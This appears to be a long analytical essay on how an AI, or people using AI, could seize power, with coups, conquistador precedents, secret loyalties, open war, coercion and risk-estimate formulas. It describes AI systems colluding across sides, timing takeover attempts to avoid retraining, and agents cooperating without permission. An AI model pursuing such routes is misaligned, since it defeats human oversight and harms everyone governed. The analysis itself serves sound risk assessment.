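A developer can also make copies less alike by training them differently or mixing models from several companies. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Coordination would then be somewhat harder, since copies that have learned different things have more to explain to each other.

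In a conflict, identical copies have a further weakness. A trick that fools one will probably fool most of the others, whereas a trick that fools one soldier or bank clerk often fails on the next. Defenders who can obtain the same model could test tricks on it privately, thousands of times if necessary, before they face the opposing copies.

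## How to work out what a given power grab requires

Defenders can probe an opposing AI for weaknesses only if they know they are in a fight. A coup may be over before most of the country hears about it, while an open war would put every government on alert. So anyone who argues that an AI could seize power should say how it would do so and who would be in the way. They can then work out in four steps what the power grab requires.

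1. Name the route, such as a military coup or a world war.
2. Break the route into steps, and list whom the AI, or the people using it, would have to beat at each one.
3. Ask whether those opponents would be alert, whether they would act together and whether they would have AI of their own.
4. Take the hardest step as the requirement, because failure at any step ends the attempt.

Suppose somebody rates the difficulty of each step out of 10. A route with steps rated 2, 3 and 9 is harder than one with three steps rated 6, although its ratings add up to less. An attacker who is free to choose needs to manage only the easiest route. If D(r, s) is the difficulty of step s on route r, the overall requirement is

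min over r of (max over s of D(r, s)).

One step may take unusual powers of persuasion and another ten thousand trucks, so a single number doesn't really capture difficulty. It is safer to record both the comparison class the AI has to beat at the hardest step and the money, machines, allies and legal standing it needs there.

### Three conquests

The usual evidence that a small force can take over a much larger society comes from the sixteenth century. In a 2020 post, Daniel Kokotajlo described three European conquerors as precedents for an AI takeover, but warned that he was not a historian.

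Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. The emperor received Cortés, who took him hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital drove the Spaniards out in 1520, but Cortés came back the next year and captured the city.

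Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers by promising that he came in peace, then seized him in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and, in several battles, with fewer cannons than his enemies.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over, and that somewhat better technology and somewhat more cunning than its opponents might be enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so he attributes part of Cortés's success to strategy and diplomacy. He guesses that the conquerors were good at these because Spain and Portugal had been mounting similar expeditions for decades.

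Applying the four steps to Cortés's conquest shows that the hardest part was the siege of 1521, because by then the defenders knew what he wanted. Getting into the capital earlier had been fairly easy, because the emperor let him in. Kokotajlo estimates that there were between 80,000 and 300,000 defending warriors in the siege. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

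Historians have stressed these allies for some time. A 2021 article published by Oxford University Press says that tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought, guided and translated, and so rejects the story that 500 Spaniards toppled an empire. Another Oxford University Press article, on the siege, says that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. The historian Matthew Restall argues that local people pursued their own political aims on both sides, and the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* calls the conquest in many respects a civil war.

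Cortés therefore needed to persuade the Aztec empire's enemies that they could beat it together, and to stay in charge of them until they had, but he did not need a force that could beat the empire on its own. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

### How much disease explains

Readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Smallpox broke out in Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war.

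Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés was well into his conquest, and that it hit his local allies as well. By his rough calculation, if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90%, the conquerors would have beaten a society a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand times, which would still be remarkable. One critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command breaks and nobody brings in the harvest.

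The critic seems right about the Incas, whose civil war followed the death of their emperor in an epidemic. But as Kokotajlo points out, disease cannot explain Afonso's victories. Afonso's case has a different weakness, because he captured ports rather than empires, and he too relied on local allies. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (2008) says the causes of European expansion in this period have been in dispute ever since. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had read some history books since writing the post and his overall opinion had not changed.

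### Small forces and divided societies

In all three cases the defenders were divided, and a simple model of battle shows how much that matters. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when everyone on one side can shoot at anyone on the other, an army's strength grows with the square of its size. Suppose an attacker has 250 tanks and each of five neighbors has 100 equally good ones. If the neighbors fight together, their 500 tanks win and about 433 survive. If they fight one after another, the attacker beats all five and has about 112 tanks left.

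To defeat k equal neighbors, an attacker has to be more than k times the size of one of them if they unite, but only more than √k times if they don't. Real wars are more complicated than this. Cortés was in an even better position because some of the neighbors joined him.

The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can take over a divided society, but hardly any evidence that it can beat a united one. This is only mildly reassuring, because societies seldom fight as one. The attackers don't have to be united either. Cortés was defying his superiors, and Pizarro fought other conquistadors before the conquest of Peru was over.

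Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures, which is too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had failed to arrest Cortés, took several hundred men to Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Neither Florida nor the Maya region had a single emperor for the Spaniards to capture. Division can hurt defenders by giving an attacker more potential allies, but it can also help them because there is no one person whose orders everybody obeys.

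One reader asked Kokotajlo why small, capable groups don't take over countries more often today. One reason the reader suggested was that a leading nation might punish them. News also travels faster now. The Incas apparently did not know what Cortés had done to the Aztec emperor, but a modern government would hear of a similar kidnapping within hours.

### Why coups succeed

Small groups still take over countries, mostly from the inside. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Attempts led by officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for attempts led by other officers.

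Insiders' and outsiders' coups differ in how close the plotters were to power, and rank is a poor guide to that. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he helped to overthrow Egypt's king in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and his coauthors count the first as an outsiders' coup and the second as an insiders' coup, because by 1954 Nasser sat on the ruling military council. Insiders may also do better partly because they can wait for a good moment.

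Leaders who already hold office succeed even more often. Writing in Asia Times, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 "self-coups" since 1945, in which a democratically elected leader broke the law to stay in office or gain more power. More than four in five succeeded.

Military strength does not explain this pattern very well. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarizes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's explanation that a coup is a coordination game. Each officer wants to do what the others are doing, so the plotters win if they convince everybody that they have already won.

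A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how sensitive such a situation can be to small changes. Suppose the first of ten commanders will join a coup alone, the second will join once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten join. If the second commander instead waits for two others, the first acts, nobody follows, and the coup fails, though the army's loyalties have hardly changed. But if the plotters then convince everyone, falsely, that six commanders have joined, all ten join.

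In the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, but Yeltsin's people convinced the public and the army that troops were deserting the coup. The plotters lost confidence that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the coup failed even though all the high-level officers supported it.

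Singh's theory leaves some things out. Turkish plotters seized television stations in 2016, as he would have recommended, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beliefs about who ought to rule can settle in advance which side everyone expects to win. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Hardly any officer would defy him, because they considered him divine.

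South Korea's attempted self-coup of December 2024 shows that alert and united defenders can stop a power grab within hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent elite troops to key institutions. The German research institute GIGA (2025) describes how he had politicized the security services beforehand. But 190 of the 300 members of the National Assembly, including 18 from Yoon's own party, reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law.

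### How AI could change a coup

Chin and Wright find that self-coups mostly fail when military and party elites defect, and that soldiers may get nervous when crowds fill the streets. A leader who had replaced those elites and soldiers with AI systems would not have this problem.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the point in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could let a few people seize a state:

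- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader and not to the law.
- Somebody who helps to build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would pass unnoticed into the armies and ministries that later use them.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers.

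How much ability an AI needs depends on the method of taking power. To replace a soldier or a tax official, it has to do that one job about as well as a competent person, so the comparison class is a single person. The leader also needs many machines and the authority to install them. A secret loyalty is harder because it has to get past the specialists who inspect the system before an army buys it, so the comparison class is an expert team. Sole access to the best AI helps most when the obstacle is the defenders' cybersecurity staff and military planners, who are also expert teams.

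A plotter does not need to automate the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. In the case of the ten commanders, a few hundred robots under one person's control could take the first commander's role and prompt the others to move.

The AI might also take power for itself. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from theirs) to take over. They would have to trust the AI with the coup, and they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time.

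### Open conflict with all the major powers

An AI at war with every major power would face alert opponents with nuclear weapons, AI of their own and strong reasons to unite.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines ASI as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and examines what it would have to do to give one country a decisive military advantage. It would have to remove other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation and beat every plausible coalition of armies and rival AI systems at the time. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the nuclear threat with the example of the United States, which might win a war against China but does not start one because it is unwilling to lose, say, a major city.

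An attacker would have to be nearly perfect to remove that threat. Suppose it has a 99% chance of stopping each enemy warhead, on the ground or in flight, independently of the others.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 100 | Chance of stopping all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI could be better than every general and every air-defense team and still fall short of these figures. The chances would not be independent if one flaw could disable a country's whole arsenal, and an attacker would hope to find such a flaw. But countries that worry about this keep weapons on submarines, on trucks and in silos so that no single failure disables all of them.

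Retaliation might also deter an AI less than it deters a government, because an AI has no cities to lose. It does have data centers, power stations and chip factories, so the threat works to the extent that the AI depends on them and its enemies know where they are.

Speed matters as well. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the AI's military advantage grew gradually, other countries could keep up by building or stealing similar systems, or could attack the project before it was finished. So they think only a very rapid jump in ability would produce a decisive advantage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI describe a world in which governments hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. This arrangement is stable only if governments can see what their rivals are doing and can reach the equipment, and Barnett and Scher are unsure that either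 condition will last.

Here the AI should be compared with a whole civilization and its tools. An AI that can invent new weapons might get around some of the obstacles, but it would still have to build and use those weapons before the other side reacted.

### AI on the defenders' side

If several companies and governments have AI systems of similar ability, an attacking AI has to beat the others too. The formula for teams of copies gives a rough idea of the lead it would need. Suppose the attacker controls a tenth of the world's AI computing power, the defenders use all the rest, and both sides lose effort to coordination with a parallel exponent of 0.75. The defenders have nine times as many copies, so each attacking copy has to do 9^0.75, or about 5.2, times as much work as a defending one. If half of the defenders' computing power is busy with ordinary work, the figure falls to 3.1. If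 only one country with a tenth of the world's computing power fights back, the attacker needs no lead. These numbers illustrate the effect of unity among the defenders, but they are not predictions, because a war is not a single project.

Uniting against a common enemy takes time. France fought one coalition after another for more than twenty years before its enemies held together long enough to take Paris in 1814. Katzke and Futerman compare the race to build ASI to a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer that everybody hold back but will race if it expects the others to. Governments facing a hostile AI might have a similar problem, because each would want the others to join the fight but might fear that a rival would use the emergency to get ahead.

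Good AI helps defenders more against some threats than others. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about plans to rely on defensive technology, because some weapons, such as biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

The defenders' AI systems might also collude with the attacker's, since they may be copies of the same model or have similar goals. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be good at coordinating, and thinks they could take over while competing fiercely with each other, as the conquistadors did. In the example above, if a third of the defenders' AI changed sides, the attacker would have 40% of the world's computing power against 60%. Each attacking copy would then have to do only about 1.4 times as much work as a defending one, instead of 5.2 times.

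Nobody knows how likely this is. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents found each other and started cooperating without permission, but they were working on similar tasks and had no reason to refuse. AI systems with different goals would have to agree on how to share the world, and such agreements can be broken, as Cortés's allies learned. People can also make collusion riskier by rewarding any system that reports another for proposing it. A defender who relies on a single model has none of these protections, so it matters whether the defenders' AI systems come from different developers and whether anybody has checked how they behave when another AI asks for help.

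### Authority that people hand over

If people let an AI run the tax system, the arrangement becomes a power grab only when they want the authority back and can't get it.

For about a century before 751, officials called mayors of the palace commanded the Frankish army and governed for kings who had little power. Then the mayor Pepin, with the pope's approval, sent the last of these kings to a monastery and took the crown. His family had been running the kingdom for generations, so he did not have to defeat it.

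To be given authority over a job, an AI only has to compare well with whoever does it now. An AI that plans a city's bus routes better and more cheaply than the planning office will probably get the work without having to defeat anyone there. Competition adds pressure, since a company or an army that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that does not. War could speed up these transfers, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, where AI advisers end up in charge of the side they helped.

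The last step is keeping the authority when people object, which gets easier the later they do. If an AI runs only the buses, the city can switch it off and put up with some delays. Once AI systems run the army, the power grid and the banks, people would have to do without all three while they took back control. At first, then, the AI's opponents are a whole civilization with its tools, but they lose those tools as AI systems take them over.

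If people object late enough, the hardest step is winning the jobs, so the AI should be compared with the expert teams who now do them. If they object early, the AI has to resist civilization as a whole. The route also requires legal standing, or officials who keep signing the contracts.

This is the hardest of the four routes for defenders to notice, because it has no start date and each step may look like a sensible purchase. But it is also the slowest, so people have many chances to keep a manual override or to set a date when the AI's authority expires.

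### Coercion by threat of mass harm

Someone who can't defeat a society might still threaten it with a catastrophe. An expert team's ability could be enough to make such a threat, if Barnett and Scher are right that some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

Ruling by threat is harder. Even while only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons deter attacks well but do little to help a country force concessions from others. One reason is that a threat to kill millions over a minor demand is hard to believe.

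Blackmail also reveals that there is a blackmailer. Security services around the world would start looking for the weapon and whoever controls it, using whatever AI they had. If they might find it next month, a government has reason to stall. To rule for years, an AI would have to maintain its threat despite that whole effort, so its abilities should be compared with those of a whole civilization and its tools.

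Governments might accept a smaller demand, such as leaving the AI running. The threat would then work as deterrence, which history suggests is much easier. The AI would not have seized power, but it would have gained time to try another route.

The threat is less believable if the AI would suffer from carrying it out. An AI that needs people to run its power stations would be threatening its own electricity supply. An AI that could do without people would make a more believable threat and be much more dangerous.

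### Dependence on people after victory

An AI that takes power also has to keep it, which requires working hardware. Chips wear out, cooling systems break down, and power stations need fuel and repairs. As of late 2026, people do almost all of this work, and making new chips takes a supply chain that spans several continents. An AI that killed its workforce would soon depend on its stock of spare parts. Anyone who thinks an AI could win a war therefore has to explain how it would keep itself running over the following ten years.

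One answer is that the AI would keep people working. Pizarro's men ruled the Incas through Manco Inca, an emperor they had chosen. He later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital, and his followers drifted away. During the Second World War, factories in occupied France and Belgium produced goods for Germany for about four years. Most people under occupation need their wages, and a general strike, like a coup, is a coordination game.

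Another answer is that the AI would wait until robots could do the work before it moved against anyone. It would then no longer depend on people, but it would have to keep its plan hidden while a robot industry grew, and building an industry is a pooled-effort task that many people would see.

Relying on people's work increases the capability needed for a power grab most when an AI wants to get rid of those people. It hardly matters when a person uses AI to take over a state, because the population would still be there and working.

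### The routes compared

| Route | Hardest step | State of the opponents | Comparison class that binds | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict with all major powers | Preventing nuclear retaliation and beating a coalition | Alert, likely to unite in time, with their own AI | Civilization with its tools | A great power's weapons and industry |
| Coup inside one powerful state | Getting the security forces to obey or stand aside | Often taken by surprise, with only hours to unite; their AI may answer to the plotters | An expert team, or single soldiers and officials if the leader openly replaces them | An insider's position and some loyal forces |
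| Authority that people hand over | Keeping it when people object | Alert late, divided and dependent on the AI | Expert teams if people object late; civilization if they object early | Legal standing |
| Coercion by threat of mass harm | Keeping the threat alive for years | Alert at once, and likely to unite against large demands | Civilization with its tools; an expert team for small demands | A weapon nobody can find or disable |

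An AI that only matches good expert teams could meet the ability requirement for a coup and for some gradual transfers of authority, if somebody gives it the position it needs. An argument that such an AI would take power through open war with every government relies on one of the hardest routes in the table.

The routes can also be taken in sequence. Katzke and Futerman note that whoever controls an ASI inside the United States, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have an advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreign armies. If they took over at home, they would already have an economy, an army and nuclear weapons when they faced the other major powers, so the AI would have to supply only the difference between what one great power can do and what it takes to dominate the others.

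## How to turn the comparison into a risk estimate

An AI that matches a good expert team might be able to carry out a coup for whoever commands it and still lose an open war against the major powers. A single figure for "the risk from superhuman AI" doesn't show this difference. It is more useful to estimate which comparison class AI will surpass and how much that would help with a particular power grab.

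### A sum over levels

Start with a route and a period, for example an AI taking over the world by open conflict before 2050. Let L be the largest comparison class that AI beats in that period at the tasks the route requires. L can be single people, expert teams or civilization with its tools. The risk is then

Σ P(L) × P(attempt, given L) × P(success, given L and an attempt),

where Σ means adding up the results for the three levels. P(L) is the chance that AI reaches level L and goes no further. A future in which AI ends up beating civilization therefore counts only once, at the top level, even though AI passed the other two on the way.

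The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI comes to beat the best individuals but not expert teams, a 20% chance that it beats expert teams but not civilization, and a 10% chance that it beats civilization. In the remaining 40% of cases it never beats the best individuals, and the example ignores any risk from those cases. The chance of an attempt is 10% at every level. Each column of the table uses a different set of success rates for an attempt at the three levels, ordered from the lowest level to the highest.

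| Highest class AI beats | Success 1%, 10%, 90% | Success 90% at every level | Success 30%, 50%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single people (30%) | 0.03% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Expert teams (20%) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Civilization (10%) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Total risk | 1.1% | 5.4% | 2.8% |

If we assume that any AI better than every individual would almost certainly win, as in the middle column, the risk is nearly five times as high as in the first column. Both columns use the same estimates of how capable AI will become and how often it will try to take over, so the whole difference comes from assuming that an AI able to beat any individual could also beat civilization.

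The last column is for someone who accepts the distinction but expects many copies of the AI to work well together against poorly coordinated defenders. That raises the lower two success rates a lot, and the total is about half the middle column's. If you can't decide between the first and last columns, averaging them gives about 2%.

The choice of column also affects what seems worth doing. Suppose an agreement between governments kept AI from getting past expert teams, so that the 10% in the bottom row moved up a row. The risk would fall from 1.1% to 0.3% in the first column but only from 2.8% to 2.4% in the last, and it would not change in the middle one.

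### Attempts

Assuming a constant 10% chance of an attempt keeps the arithmetic simple, but the real chance probably depends on the level. An AI that can judge its own prospects has reason to wait if it expects to become stronger, and reason to hurry if it expects its developer to retrain or replace it. If weak systems mostly wait, attempts at the lower levels will be rarer, but a larger share will succeed because fewer will be hopeless.

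The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds. So the last factor has to be the chance that at least one attempt in the period succeeds. An AI's attempts would not really be independent, though, since people who had stopped the first would be watching for the second.

The risk that people will use AI to seize power needs a separate estimate, because those people supply the motive. There were 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017, or about seven a year, so an attempt somewhere is close to certain over a few decades. It is uncertain whether the plotters will have better AI than the people trying to stop them, and whether their country will be powerful enough for their attempt to matter to the rest of the world.

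### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it: 80%.
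3. It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65%.
5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

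The relevant kind of AI must be able to make plans, understand what power would let it do, and beat the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. This compares AI with single people, and only at some tasks, so Carlsmith's 65% for the first step is much easier to defend than a 65% chance of AI beating civilization by 2070 would be.

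The fifth step covers most of the distance between beating the best humans and beating everyone. Its 40% has to be an average over AI systems of very different strength. As an invented example, suppose that when AI does a trillion dollars of damage, there is a 40% chance that it can beat only individuals, a 30% chance that it can beat expert teams but not civilization, and a 30% chance that it can beat civilization. If its chances of disempowering humanity in those three cases are 10%, 30% and 90%, the average is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.27 = 40%.

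Someone sure that the AI could beat only individuals would assign the fifth step 10% and get a total risk of 1.3%, while someone sure that it could beat a whole civilization would assign it 90% and get 11.6%. They could both agree with Carlsmith about everything else, including how hard alignment is.

The fourth step makes the first person's position a little harder to defend. An AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage has shown that it can turn ability into power, so it is probably stronger than the weakest system that meets Carlsmith's definition. But a disaster of that size would alert every government, and the defenders might unite.

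A very high risk estimate requires near certainty about every factor. For three factors to multiply to 90%, they have to average about 97%. That leaves hardly any room for the possibility that AI gets stuck at the level of a good expert team, or that it has no goal of taking over.

### What the arrival forecasts are about

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can help with P(L), but only for the comparison class that each forecast names.

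Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep the AI and fire its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The definition compares the AI with an expert team in one field, and that team has to work without AI, which every real research team now uses.

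They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. That definition covers far more fields than AI research but compares the AI with individuals.

The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was an assessment by METR. They report that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8).

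Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They deserve credit for changing their minds in public so quickly, but the change also suggests that a forecast like this can be badly wrong within a few months.

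Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most of them put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so those methods could all be wrong in the same direction. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

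A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much slower arrival. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

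These dates are more than twenty years apart, and the different definitions make the disagreement larger. Beating the 90th-percentile professional is easier than matching the top expert, so a TED-AI should pass the panel's ability test, though it might fail the cost test. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of the easier milestone by 2039, whereas Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance of the harder one before 2028.

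Part of the gap comes from timing, since the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before most of the year's famous results. Its members expected the longest 80% time horizon to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026. On May 8, METR put one of Anthropic's models at three hours and six minutes. By November, METR was reporting a 50% horizon of about a work week. If success falls off as it did on METR's original tasks, that implies an 80% horizon of around eight hours, which the median expert had expected in 2030. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are different, but the panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress on this measure.

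Neither forecast gives the chance that AI will beat civilization, and the invented example shows why that omission matters. In the first column of the table, AI has a 60% chance of at least beating individuals. If a new forecast persuades you to raise that to 90%, the risk depends on where you put the extra 30 points. Spreading them in the same proportions as before raises the risk from 1.1% to 1.7%, while putting them all at the top level raises it to 3.8%. So how worrying it is to hear that AI is arriving sooner depends on how capable you expect it to become once it arrives.

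### If AI passes the levels within months

Some people will accept the distinction between individuals, teams and civilization but see little practical value in it, because AI may pass all three within months. They expect no long period in which AI outperforms every expert but not humanity as a whole, so they consider planning for one a waste of time.

In the formula, this objection is a claim about P(L). Suppose that, of the 60% chance of beating individuals in the example, 48 percentage points now belong to the top level and 6 to each of the other two levels. Even with the cautious success rates in the first column, the risk is then 4.4%, not far below the 5.4% we get by ignoring the distinction between levels. So the objection would be strong if AI did improve that fast.

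The AI Futures Project modeled how fast AI might progress from a Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI. In some runs this takes months. In others the acceleration fades, and AI reaches ASI only after the company has obtained more computing power. The result depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. As AI gets better at this, research speeds up, but the easy ideas also run out. If the gains in taste outweigh the loss of easy ideas, each doubling of the AI's effect on research takes less time than the one before.

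Let T be the length of the first doubling, and b the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b),

or simply n × T if b is 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months, which is an invented figure, and shows how long ten doublings would take. Ten doublings multiply the effect by about a thousand.

| b | Time for ten doublings |
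|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 months |
| 1 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 8 years and 8 months |

In the model's median case, b is 1.2 when taste is the only thing improving. It is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. This calculation leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten all these times.

In December 2025, the project's Eli Lifland adjusted the results using his own judgment. He gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automating a company's coding to ASI in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years, leaving 40% for a longer wait or for ASI never arriving. He might now think a fast transition is more likely, since the November update found that the model had underestimated progress. The update also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which ASI arrives in around a year if better software can sustain the acceleration by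 itself, which is what most of the argument is about.

The AI Futures Project defines ASI by how far it surpasses the best individuals. Even if ASI arrived quickly, someone would still have to show that it could win a conflict with humanity as a whole.

### What could slow the passage

Genewein and colleagues discuss several frictions between human-level AI and ASI, without claiming to know how strong they are.

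Diminishing returns could slow AI's progress from outperforming individuals to outperforming a whole civilization. By one estimate, "effective compute", which combines the amount and quality of hardware with the efficiency of software, grows about tenfold a year. A factor of about 2.5 comes from growing investment, and the rest from better hardware and algorithms. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, this growth allows one step a year. At that rate, the progress could take many years, unless AI researchers make effective compute grow much faster.

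Good training data could also run out, though Genewein and colleagues think AI may be able to generate replacement data through practice. They also point to the cost of running the most advanced models and to tasks that still need people. They mention but leave aside the machines through which AI acts on the world and laws that limit what it may do.

Growth in AI capability that feeds on itself would probably level off at some point in an S-shaped curve, as such growth usually does in a finite world. Nobody knows whether the curve would flatten just above the best human experts or far above the abilities of a whole civilization. We can't work this out from the speed of early growth, because an explosive curve and an S-shaped one look much the same at first.

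These frictions mostly affect what AI can work out, and gaining power adds further delays. An AI that became better than all the world's scientists in March would still need a great power's weapons and industry to win an open war, and it could not build those by April. Years could pass between passing the top level and being able to win such a war. We can count on much less delay before a coup, because the army, the power stations and the chain of command already exist and the plotters only have to take them over.

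### What a few months are good for

A few months is enough time for some precautions but far too little for others. A company could limit who may give orders to its best model, require a second person's approval for dangerous actions, or stop using the model internally. A government could keep a particular AI out of its armed forces. But a treaty with inspections would probably take years to negotiate, and replacing vulnerable cryptography across the internet takes a long time even when everyone agrees.

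So a short passage between levels is a reason to prepare the slow measures before AI reaches the first level. Lifland and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from their own forecast. They want companies to pause or slow the most advanced development now, and governments to follow with an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers.

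If AI passes quickly through a capability level, it is also less likely to make an attempt while at that level. If an AI at the expert-team level has a 10% chance of making an attempt in any one year, two years at that level give a 19% chance, and three months give less than 3%. The shorter period lowers the risk from AI at that level, but it also makes people less likely to see a clumsy attempt fail and learn from it.

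### Why the present risk is low

A risk estimate can be low for different reasons, and the reason determines how long it will stay low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment.

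Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed evidence for or against the company. Still, their reasoning fits the formula well, since they are fairly sure an attempt would fail but much less sure that no model would make one.

Two AI systems could each carry a 0.1% risk of takeover for different reasons. The first has a 10% chance of attempting a takeover and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The second would succeed 90% of the time but has only about a 0.11% chance of trying. If the first becomes capable enough to succeed 90% of the time and nothing else changes, its risk rises to 9%. The second is already that capable, so its low risk depends on its goals or safeguards and could last. Jurkovic and colleagues describe today's models as more like the first system.

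METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report, which put the risk from models automating research and development at "very low". METR did not think the report's evidence supported this. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

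That justification had weakened by the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

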